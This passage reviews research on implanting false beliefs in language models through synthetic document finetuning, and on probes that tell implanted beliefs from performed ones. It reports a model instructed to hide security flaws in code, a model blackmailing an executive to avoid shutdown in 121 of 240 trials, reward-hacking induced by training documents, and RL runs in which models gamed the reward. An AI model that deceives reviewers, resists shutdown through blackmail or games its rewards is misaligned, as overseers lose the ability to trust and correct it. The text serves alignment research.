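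The training loss excludes the tag. Half of the training documents are about cakes, so without a tag the model would learn that any text is likely to be about cakes. The tag lets the model learn that such documents follow the tag, while still learning their claims about ovens.

The documents for one fact come to about 20 million tokens. Writing them cost about $80 with Claude 3.5 Haiku, or $16 with the smaller GPT-4.1 Nano.

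The description also lets the developer specify which of many possible worlds the documents describe. If gravity followed an inverse-cube law, for example, the length of a year might change, or something else might keep it the same. If the developer states which is true, the documents will agree with one another.

### Cakes at 450°F

*Believe It or Not* compared SDF with prompting and editing on 24 false facts, implanted one at a time in Llama 3.3 70B. The facts fall into four classes by how strongly they conflict with what the model already learned.

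| Class | Example | Conflict with earlier training |
|---|---|---|
| After the model's knowledge cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | None |
| Before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Reports of one event |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Specialist knowledge |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law | Basic science or history |

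For prompting, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 20 persuasive system prompts for each fact and used the most effective one. For editing, they turned each clause of the description into a separate edit and applied AlphaEdit, the method designed to protect other facts from the change.

They then tested in three ways whether the models used the facts. For the cake fact, they gave the models downstream tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven and making a web page with a recipe. To test causal implications, they asked about temperature-related safety rules in a commercial bakery, without mentioning how hot the ovens should be. They also asked for a Fermi estimate, a rough calculation from a chain of assumptions, of a bakery's equipment maintenance budget. Hotter ovens might wear out sooner, so the implanted temperature should affect the answer.

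Another language model judged whether each response matched the false fact or the true one. Models trained with SDF used the false facts in all three kinds of test, though less reliably when the facts were egregious. Prompted models also used them, but edited models mostly did not. Another false fact was that traders unconsciously set prices according to the Fibonacci sequence. When a user asked for help with an underperforming trading algorithm, the SDF model built the supposed effect into its code and cited the invented researcher credited with discovering it. The edited model mentioned Fibonacci levels, which real traders use, but not the invented effect.

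The judge could also label a response ambiguous, and the researchers left those responses out. If 40 of 100 responses used 450°F, 10 used 350°F and 50 were ambiguous, the reported rate would be 80%. Leaving out ambiguous responses makes the rates hard to interpret on their own, although it doesn't obviously favour SDF over the other methods.

The comparison with AlphaEdit is less fair because AlphaEdit links a short subject to a short object, and many clauses don't have that form. "The amendment passed by 52% to 48%" doesn't specify which amendment, but a longer subject mixes other information into the key that the method edits. Generating more versions of each edit didn't reliably help. The results therefore show that this kind of editing is a poor way to implant a detailed story, but not that it fails on the single facts it was designed for.

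### Scrutiny, debate and longer reasoning

A prompted model can use a fact without having learned it, so the researchers also tested the models under pressure. In one test, the system prompt told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In another, the model had to find the errors in a text that assumed the false fact. In a third, Claude Sonnet 4 argued against the fact over a four-turn conversation.

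Prompted models often abandoned the fact under this pressure, and the edited models also did badly. SDF models usually kept the fact, except when it was egregiously false. In debates, they often tried to convince Claude of it using details from the implanted story.

A prompted model may find it easier to follow the instruction to distrust what it had learned, because the suspicious claim is in its prompt. An SDF model would have to work out which of its many facts was false. This may explain part of the difference, but it is also an advantage of putting a fact in the weights. The critique and the debate are fairer in this respect, because they show both kinds of model which claim is in dispute.

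Longer reasoning made little difference either. The researchers implanted six facts in Qwen3-32B, a model that can write out its reasoning before answering, and got it to reason for up to about 1,200 tokens, beyond which it only repeated itself. Belief in the false facts hardly changed, and the model changed which claim it supported partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. In one response about cakes, it wrote that 350°F is common advice but still answered 450°F after nearly 1,000 tokens of reasoning.

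The researchers suggest that training for reasoning gives models little reason to question what they have learned. If so, the result may not hold for models with more practice in checking their own assumptions. Early results on model size favour SDF. Among open models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, the larger ones believed the implanted facts at least as strongly as the smaller ones.

### Gravity and other egregious facts

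Training can implant a fact for some purposes and not for others. Wang and colleagues trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents that stated a false inverse-cube law, under which doubling the distance between two objects reduces the force between them to an eighth instead of a quarter, as under the real inverse-square law. The model then used the false law to solve a physics problem, but when shown descriptions of both laws and asked which was more likely to be true, it chose the inverse-square law. *Believe It or Not* similarly reports that a model implanted with the false law used it in physics problems but called it false when asked to criticise a text.

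The model can solve the physics problem without assessing whether the law is true, so it can apply what it learned most recently. To make the comparison, it draws on everything else it has learned about gravity. A developer who tested the implanted law only on exercises would therefore have thought the training had worked.

Wang and colleagues found that a model can also act on a claim it rejects. To make a malicious model reveal itself, they implanted the false claim that human reviewers always skip code that follows a comment such as "ignore the below code". They then instructed the model to hide security flaws in its programs. It sometimes added such comments, which would make the flaws easier to find, even though it recognised the claim as false in almost every direct comparison. Putting the claim in the prompt had the same effect, so this experiment didn't need SDF.

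The model's probabilities before training partly predict which facts will be hard to implant. In the later study, the original model was given multiple-choice questions, and the probability it assigned to the false answers accounted for roughly 60% of the variation between facts on most of the study's tests. The model's ratings of each fact's plausibility from 1 to 10 were a much weaker predictor.

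### What the documents need

*Believe It or Not* also varied the documents to find out what makes them effective. The number of different document ideas mattered most for generality. The researchers compared 40,000 documents written from many different prompts with 40,000 paraphrases of the original description. The paraphrases worked about as well on direct questions about the fact, but much worse on tests that required using it elsewhere. Training on text that always presents a fact in the same way can therefore leave it as isolated as an edit can.

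The rank of the change to the weights mattered less. The usual adapter made a rank-64 change to each matrix it applied to. A rank-one adapter did much worse after one pass through the documents but performed strongly after ten, so rank-one changes, which ROME also makes, can carry a well-integrated fact. The more important difference may be that ROME calculates its change from one prompt and answer, while SDF fits its change to thousands of documents that use the fact in different ways. The number of matrices may also matter, since an adapter usually changes many and ROME changes only one.

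Consistency was important too. Wang and colleagues at first reported that revising the documents greatly strengthened belief. In June 2025 they found that, because of a bug, the model that wrote the first drafts had never received the description of the false world, so the drafts sometimes contradicted it. After they fixed the bug, revision still helped, but less. The later experiments fit this explanation, because making poor drafts more consistent and more direct helped a lot, while making them more realistic helped much less.

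Belief usually appeared after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or about 1 million to 5 million tokens. Repeating a smaller set of documents worked as well as generating a full set for the more plausible facts, but not for egregious ones. Belief in the false claim about code comments was 80% with the full set, but 50% when 2,000 documents were repeated for the same length of training.

The model believed a claim about as strongly whether the documents cited well-known institutions, invented ones or none. More surprisingly, a warning at the top of every document that its contents were false weakened belief only in egregiously false claims. The model could easily identify the documents as false when the researchers asked about them, but apparently this didn't stop it from learning their contents. Training a model beforehand on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post about SDF had no effect on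 belief.

Training did fail to implant the facts when the researchers put the false story in conversations with a system prompt telling the model to pretend that the story was true. When they removed this prompt for testing, the model no longer asserted the false facts. They suggest that the training had strengthened a role the model was playing without changing its ordinary answers. A future model might treat synthetic documents as pretense without being told to, which would make SDF less effective on it.

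### One model for any fact

SDF needs a new training run for each set of facts. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to replace these runs with a single one. Their method, prompt-conditioned SDF, trains a model to accept any fact placed in a special tag in its system prompt.

Each training example starts with a false fact in the tag, such as that Jupiter's Great Red Spot vanished in December 2026, followed by a document that treats the fact as true. Only the document counts towards the loss. The documents cover many facts, so the model can do well by learning the general rule that whatever the tag contains is true. The training data also includes documents about true facts, as well as ordinary requests with no tag, an empty tag or a tag with an irrelevant fact in it. These are meant to preserve the model's other behaviour.

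They then test the model on facts it hasn't trained on. A response counts as belief only if it relies on the fact and never mentions the tag or the prompt, even in the written reasoning. The original Qwen3-8B met this standard at a rate of 0.09 on simple questions. Training on 100 facts raised the rate to 0.65, and 10,000 facts raised it to 0.86. Most of the gain came from the first 100 facts, and each tenfold increase after that added about 0.1. An appendix gives lower rates for answers that don't mention the prompt, 0.54 with 100 facts and 0.76 with 4,000.

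Each fact had 100 documents, so adding facts also added training. But more training alone probably doesn't explain the gain, because in a separate experiment with 40 facts, increasing the number of documents per fact from 100 to 500 raised the rate only from 0.28 to 0.32.

The same language model wrote the training facts and the main test facts, which may have made the test easier. On 50 false claims from two public datasets, the rate was only about 0.16 with 100 training facts, though it reached about 0.6 with 4,000.

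The model can defend such a fact at length. One prompt-conditioned model had a tag saying that Bill Gates founded Apple in Seattle in 1995. When a user pointed out that Apple's own website says the company began in Cupertino in 1976, the model attributed the confusion to a made-up branding campaign. On causal questions and Fermi estimates, the prompt-conditioned models came close to models trained with SDF on the individual fact, except for events after the knowledge cutoff. On practical tasks such as debugging code, they mentioned the prompt much more often.

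The prompt-conditioned model was also less likely than models trained on the individual fact to keep asserting the false fact under push-back. The user first asked whether the model was sure, then said that authoritative references stated the opposite. After both objections, the prompt-conditioned model still asserted the false fact in 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model.

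Sutradhar and Roger then added reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for acting on the fact without naming its source. This raised the push-back figure to 55% and reduced mentions of the prompt. But the reward is nearly the same as the measure of belief, so the model may have learned only to stop mentioning the tag. They acknowledge this, and they also examined the model's activations and found little sign that it represented the facts as false.

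The method also looks less promising on the largest model tested. After training on 1,000 or 4,000 facts, Qwen3.6-27B went along with the fact about 90% of the time, but at most 20% of the time without mentioning the prompt. It mostly followed the tag as an instruction, much as an ordinary prompted model would.

### Side effects

Training on thousands of documents about one subject makes a model bring that subject up too often. One false fact in *Believe It or Not* was that Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, had impressive trial results and won unanimous approval. A model trained on this fact might mention Relyvrio when a user asked what to consider in choosing a career in healthcare policy. Even when the model processed unrelated web pages, its activations shifted in a direction that revealed the subject.

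The tag and the web pages in the refined recipe reduce this problem without weakening belief much, but they don't remove it completely. When asked whether it had any surprising beliefs, a model often named the implanted fact, probably because the documents used words like "surprising" far more often than ordinary web pages do.

SDF can also blur the line between real and invented things. To measure this, Sutradhar and Roger used a test from a 2026 study by Nutter and colleagues. It asks whether something is real or fictional and compares the probabilities of the two answers:

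p = P("real") / (P("real") + P("fictional")).

If the model gives "real" a probability of 0.3 and "fictional" 0.1, then p is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75. The separation score is the average p for real things minus the average p for fictional ones, so a perfect score is 1. The researchers paired 24 invented names with real things of the same kind, for example the made-up mineral "orrenite" with olivine.

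| Model | Average p, real things | Average p, invented things | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 0.946 | 0.008 | 0.938 |
| SDF on one fact (average of 25 models) | 0.963 | 0.343 | 0.620 |
| Prompt-conditioned SDF | 0.958 | 0.116 | 0.842 |

The models became more likely to treat invented things as real, but no less likely to treat real things as real. None of the invented things was the fact they had been trained on. This probably happened because the documents present many made-up researchers and institutions as real. The effect was much smaller for famous fiction such as Hogwarts, where separation fell from 0.992 to 0.925 after SDF on one fact.

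Prompt-conditioned SDF did less damage, but its training included ordinary requests paired with the original model's answers. The paper doesn't describe using such examples, or web pages, to train the single-fact models, so the comparison may exaggerate the harm from the refined recipe. Scores on three general tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed about the same for both methods, so such tests can miss this kind of damage. Sutradhar and Roger cite Nutter and colleagues, and practical lessons that Axel Højmark and Jérémy Scheurer published in May 2026, as evidence that SDF can harm a model in ways unrelated to the implanted fact.

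Training can change the behaviour that researchers want to study. In one scenario, a model working as an email assistant learns that an executive plans to shut it down and that he is having an affair. The original Qwen3.6-27B blackmailed him in 121 of 240 trials, but after prompt-conditioned SDF and reinforcement learning it did so in 33. Stating in the tag that the situation was real made no clear difference. Because the training itself lowered the blackmail rate, the trained model is a poor guide to what the original would do if it believed the situation was real.

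Another risk is that implanting a claim about what AI models do may change what the model does, as well as what it says about itself. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright and colleagues) reports preliminary experiments with texts that discussed Claude's tendency to exploit flaws in how its work is scored, without demonstrating it. Training on these texts could make a model exploit such flaws more or less often.

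## Telling an implanted belief from a performed one

Two models might both say that cakes should bake at 450°F, write recipes with that temperature, defend it in arguments and budget for the extra wear on ovens. One may have learned the claim as knowledge, while the other still represents 350°F as correct but has learned to act as if it were 450°F. If the imitation is good enough, no behavioural test will tell the two models apart, so any difference has to be found inside them.

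*Believe It or Not* tests a crude version of the performing model. The researchers used a system prompt to tell an unmodified model to pretend to believe a false fact. On several of the usual tests, its answers agreed with the false fact about as often as one would expect from a believer. The researchers then created situations in which a wrong answer would cause real harm. The pretending model now went along with subtle falsehoods and false accounts of events before the knowledge cutoff much less often than an SDF model did. Behaviour can therefore expose a performance when keeping it up would cause harm, but a model with a strong enough reason to continue would still pass this test.

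### Four conditions for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, suggest looking for an internal tag. On their account, a model represents truth if it marks sentences as true or false, perhaps with some level of confidence, and uses the mark to help decide what to write. They set four conditions, which a representation can meet to different degrees:

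- **Accuracy:** the marks are mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer.
- **Coherence:** the marks fit together. If "Paris is in France" is marked true, "Paris is not in France" should be marked false, and rewording a sentence shouldn't change its mark.
- **Uniformity:** the same representation, read in the same way, works for every subject. A direction that means "true" for cities and "false" for numbers would fail.
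- **Use:** the marks guide what the model does.

Accuracy alone doesn't show that a classifier tracks truth, since the truth classifiers that failed on negated sentences had been over 80% accurate on common facts stated without negation. Researchers can also test for coherence, which doesn't require knowing the answers. For example, the number of stars in the Milky Way is either even or odd, so the probabilities of the two should add up to 1. But a classifier that tracks "believed by most Westerners" may be about as coherent as one that tracks "true", and about as accurate on the settled facts that researchers can use for testing.

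The accuracy condition applies to the representation as a whole, so a representation can meet it even when the implanted fact is false. We check a thermometer in the same way, against known temperatures, before trusting it on an unknown one. Herrmann and Levinstein also considered requiring only that a model's beliefs be reasonable given its evidence. Developers control that evidence, so they could deceive a model as thoroughly as Descartes's demon, and SDF does this on a small scale. Herrmann and Levinstein chose accuracy because it is easier to test, but they acknowledge that reasonableness may be the better standard for models trained on synthetic data.

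To play its part, the performing model also has to keep track of what its character would call true. That representation is accurate about everything except cakes, can be coherent and uniform, and guides the model's answers. A researcher who checked all four conditions on ordinary facts could therefore mistake it for a representation of what the model itself holds true, and it would mark the 450°F claim as true in both models. The most useful control is a model known to be pretending, because a representation of what that model itself holds true should mark the claim as false.

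### Standard truth probes

*Believe It or Not* first tested the implanted facts with an ordinary linear truth probe. The researchers trained the probe on layer 35 of the edited Llama 3.3 70B, using 200 right and wrong answers to unrelated questions, such as whether a description of a Colombian airline is about a company or an artist. They then filled in multiple-choice questions about each implanted fact with either the real answer or the implanted one, and measured how often the probe classed the implanted answer as true and the real one as false.

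The score was high for SDF models on most facts, though not on the most egregious ones. But it was also high for models that were only given the fact in a persuasive system prompt, and those models often abandoned the fact under pressure.

The probe may be right about both. A system prompt might change what a model represents as true for the length of a conversation, and a later instruction might change it back. Alternatively, the probe may detect which answer the context calls for. That would be "450°F" for any model following its system prompt, whether or not it represented the claim as true. This is a real possibility because the probe learned from an assistant's right and wrong answers, and the right answer was always also the one the question called for. Von Klinski and colleagues found that several published truth probes largely tracked this kind of compliance.

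The researchers also ran the probe while a system prompt warned the model that it had just learned something false. The score fell more for prompted models than for SDF models, which matches their behaviour. But both explanations predict that result, since the warning changes both the evidence in the context and the expected answer. Running the probe on the pretending model would be more informative.

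The probe's results also varied by format. Its agreement with the implanted facts was weaker on ordinary chat answers, but it also classed many false chat answers as true in the unmodified model, so it may not work well in that format.

### Probes trained to catch implanted facts

The same study tested whether anything in the activations separates implanted falsehoods from genuine knowledge. The researchers used documents to implant 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a single copy of Llama 3.1 8B. They also included 20 facts that they had not implanted. They trained a probe on statements about 59 of the 60 facts, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each fact. They called the probes adversarial because they labeled the implanted falsehoods as false in training, so the probe could learn a direction that distinguishes them from true facts.

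The 20 implanted true facts are an important control. Without them, the probe could do well by detecting any sign that the model had learned a claim from synthetic documents. A probe that relied on such signs would wrongly class these 20 facts as false.

These probes detected most of the implanted falsehoods, but missed all of the false claims about events after the model's knowledge cutoff and three of the five about events before it.

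A good measure of belief should produce the misses seen on false claims about events after the model's training cutoff. For example, only information the model never had shows that Indonesia did not withdraw its BRICS application, so nothing in the model contradicts the documents saying it did. A representation of what the model holds true should therefore mark the claim as true.

*Believe It or Not* describes the missed facts as linearly indiscriminable from genuine knowledge, which slightly overstates the result. The experiment shows only that a direction learned from the other 59 facts doesn't distinguish the missed one from genuine knowledge. Another direction might, although it would not be a general marker of falsehood.

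When the researchers left the implanted true facts out of the training, the probe caught more of the claims about events before the cutoff. It still missed all the claims about events after the cutoff and some of the others. The improvement presumably came from detecting signs of synthetic training, which don't show whether the model accepts a claim.

The researchers warn that a model may represent an implanted fact differently from other facts and still believe it. A person can remember learning one fact at school and another from yesterday's newspaper, and believe both. But a capable model that knew about synthetic document finetuning (SDF) could notice how it had learned a fact and become suspicious, so a harmless difference in representation could lead it to disbelieve the fact.

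### "Hypothetical" and "normal"

To find out what the adversarial probe relied on, the researchers trained a mass-mean version on all 60 facts. They took the inner product of its direction with each feature direction from a sparse autoencoder and examined the 20 largest values. Positive values point towards "true" and negative ones towards "implanted and false".

| What seems to activate the feature | Inner product with the probe |
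|---|---|
| False claims about geography and history | −0.36 |
| Conspiracy theories and unsupported claims | −0.29 |
| "What if" questions about physics | −0.26 |
| Cautious or traditional choices | 0.31 |
| True/false labels and other classifications | 0.33 |
| Things that are normal or typical | 0.34 |

A truth probe should contain the features for false claims. The features for normal and traditional things probably come from the documents' frequent words of surprise. A probe could then identify an implanted falsehood because the model had learned to call it surprising. If so, better documents would remove that part of the difference without making the model believe the fact more firmly.

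The "what if" feature is more interesting because it suggests that the model may represent implanted facts a little like suppositions, which is close to what one would expect from a performance. But the label needs checking, because "impossible" fits the published examples as well as "hypothetical" does. The examples are about a baseball thrown at 90% of the speed of light, a snail crawling around the moon and an elephant lifted by a helium balloon, and in all three the assistant replies that something in the scenario is impossible. If "impossible" is the better label, the feature would suggest that the model rejects the implanted facts rather than entertaining them. Checking whether the feature also activates on questions about possible events, such as what would happen if a city doubled its bus fares, could help decide between the labels.

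### Looking for the word "false"

Sutradhar and Roger used the Jacobian lens to check whether their ordinary SDF models and their prompt-conditioned ones, which take their facts from the tag, were disposed to call a fact false. At each token and layer of Qwen3-8B, they counted how many of the lens's top ten words were on a list of 50 terms such as "wrong", "mistaken" and "refute". The terms are mostly Chinese because the lens often produces Chinese words for this model. They averaged the counts over the middle layers, so a score of 0.5 means an average of one falsity word for every two top-ten lists.

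These are the scores at the end of the system prompt, when the model has just finished reading the fact:

| Model | Fact in the tag | Falsity words in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| SDF on one fact | The false fact it learned | 0.006 |
| SDF on one fact | A false fact that another model learned | 0.324 |
| Prompt-conditioned SDF | True | 0.010 |
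| Prompt-conditioned SDF | False | 0.013 |

The pattern was the same while the models were answering questions, and reinforcement learning didn't change it. If a model would have rejected the fact, Sutradhar and Roger instead had it process an answer from the prompt-conditioned model, so every readout came from text that asserted the fact.

The original model is a rough example of a performer. It sometimes goes along with a fact in the tag, nearly always mentioning where the fact came from. The lens shows words like "false" after the model reads such a fact. The SDF models still flagged other models' false facts, so their training had not simply removed such words from the readouts.

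The prompt-conditioned models do worse on that comparison. When Sutradhar and Roger put ordinary false statements in the system prompt without the tag, the original model scored 1.74 and the trained models scored 0.31 to 0.34. With the statements inside the tag, the original model scored 1.46 and the trained models at most 0.01. Training had therefore made the models less disposed to treat anything in the system prompt as false, and the tag removed most of the disposition that remained. Fitting a new lens to each trained model gave the same results, so the old lens did not cause the low scores.

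A more basic limit is that the lens shows what a model is disposed to say. The training documents never call their facts false, so training on them should make the word "false" less likely whether or not the model accepts the facts. The word might therefore disappear from the lens even if the model is only performing the belief. Gurnee and colleagues found that models use properties such as tense without the property's name appearing in the lens. A model could likewise treat a claim as false without "false" being among the lens's top words, so finding the word is more informative than not finding it.

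Sutradhar and Roger also compared the readouts with the results of their push-back test on the same 80 facts. The original model, which almost never held on to the false fact, had by far the highest falsity score. Within a single model, the falsity scores matched the test results less consistently. The model with added reinforcement learning was more likely to give up facts with higher falsity scores (a rank correlation of −0.37). In the prompt-conditioned model without the added reinforcement learning, the correlation was 0.03, so the lens did not predict which facts the model would keep. This may be because nearly all of that model's scores were close to zero.

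### Rewarding the signs of belief

A test of belief is useful only if believers and performers tend to get different results, and training on the test can remove that difference. Suppose a believing model passes 90% of the time and a performing one 10%. If the two kinds are equally likely beforehand, the probability that a model which passes is a believer is

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.9.

If training teaches performers to pass 90% of the time as well, the probability becomes 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.9) = 0.5, so the researcher learns nothing from a pass.

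The reinforcement learning in Sutradhar and Roger's study carries this risk because its reward was nearly the same as their main measure of belief. The reward does not favour a model that accepts the fact over one that merely hides that the fact came from the prompt.

Their unsuccessful runs show how readily models learn shortcuts during training. In one, the reward gave some credit to answers that referred to the prompt indirectly. The models acted on the fact 95% of the time, but on direct questions 78% to 93% of those answers cited the prompt. Another version required at least 200 characters of reasoning, and 17% of the responses that earned the reward did not show genuine belief. When the researchers raised the learning rate, the model stopped reasoning almost entirely, yet its belief rate was a perfect 1.0, the best of any model they trained.

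The lens readout should be more trustworthy than the belief rate because it was not part of the reward. It still isn't fully independent of the reward, because the reward favours asserting the fact and the lens measures what a model is disposed to say. Gurnee and colleagues had already shown that training a model on what it would say can change its J-lens readouts when nobody asks.

Choosing a method by its test results can have a milder version of the same effect. *Believe It or Not* tried several variations of each method and used the best-performing ones, so their scores may be slightly inflated. A developer who adjusted a method until a truth probe gave the desired result would have the same problem. The safest evidence comes from a test that was not used in training or in choosing the method.

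### Traces of the training

Implanting a fact can also leave marks that have no connection with whether the model accepts it. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran finetuned models and their originals on 10,000 unrelated web texts. For each of the first five tokens, they calculated the average difference at the middle layer:

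δ = average of (h_finetuned − h_original).

If training on cake documents changed only what a model knows about cakes, δ should contain little about cakes, because hardly any of the texts mention them. But the researchers could easily detect the baking content in δ. They used a technique called Patchscope, which inserts δ into a prompt that gets a model to repeat a word, and the top words for one cake model included "Culinary" and "masterful". When they added δ to the model's activations during a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model began writing about a "Cake Baking Method".

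They studied 33 finetuned models, 20 of which had learned false facts through SDF. An AI agent that had these readings and could ask each model five questions identified at least the broad aim of the training in 91% of cases. An agent that could ask 50 questions but had no readings did so in 39%. For the SDF models, naming the topic counted as success, while higher grades required identifying particular claims. Across all the models, the agent with readings reached a grade of 4 or 5 out of 5 in only 30% of cases. The traces are therefore more useful for identifying the subject of the training than its details.

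Such traces can be present before a conversation begins. When Blasi Núñez and colleagues had a verbaliser describe the differences between finetuned models and their originals, the most informative tokens came before the user's message.

Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by representing "cakes" all the time. To test this, they replaced the finetuned activation's component along δ with the original model's. For example, if δ points along the second coordinate, an original activation of (1, 0.5) and a finetuned one of (1.2, 2.5) give (1.2, 0.5). The replacement made all three models they tested worse at predicting the finetuning documents and two of them better at predicting ordinary web text, as one would expect if δ came from overfitting. The third, Gemma 3 1B, got slightly worse at predicting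 web text, but almost any replacement had that effect on it.

Mixing other text into the training weakens the traces. Adding 4,000 web pages to 40,000 synthetic documents reduced the traces substantially. When there were as many web pages as synthetic documents, the agent could no longer reliably name even the topic. In Llama 3.2 1B, the first 4,000 pages brought the traces down to the level of an unmodified model, but the model also learned the false facts less well. The other two models had a similar but much smaller trade-off. A missing trace can therefore mean that the training was cleaner or that the model learned less of the fact.

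These results also affect how to interpret the adversarial probes. To save computation, the researchers did not mix web pages into that model's training documents. The documents covered 40 subjects, so no single topic would have dominated, but features that most of them shared, such as a tone of surprise, could still have left a trace for the probes to use.

### What each test needs "true" to mean

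Both of the imagined models could have learned about cakes from similar documents, so a trace of cakes would not distinguish them. They differ in their attitude to the claim, which the believer holds true and the performer supposes or acts as if it were true. Chalmers points out that a translation that gives only the proposition leaves out this attitude. Each test relies on the assumption that its result reflects the attitude, and each result has a rival explanation that further evidence would need to rule out.

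| Test | Rival explanation | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Standard truth probe | The direction marks the answer that the context calls for | It reads "false" in a model known to be pretending |
| Adversarial probe | The direction marks synthetic or surprising text | It still works when true and false facts come from documents with the same style and tone |
| Falsity words in the J-lens | The model has only become less disposed to say "false" | Words for falsity do appear in a model trained to pretend convincingly |
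| Activation differences | The trace marks the subject of the training | It differs between models trained to believe and to pretend on the same subject |

A direction that passed these checks would still have to meet the condition of use, and testing that requires an intervention. A researcher could use ordinary facts to find a candidate direction for "held true", then reverse it for the claim about 450°F. In the believer, this should return the recipes and the oven budgets to 350°F. In the performer, the recipes should stay at 450°F because they follow the role, but the model should now also give 450°F where it would otherwise abandon the role, such as when a wrong temperature would hurt someone. If neither model changes in these ways, the direction is probably not what the models use to represent what they hold true, however well it separates true sentences from false ones.
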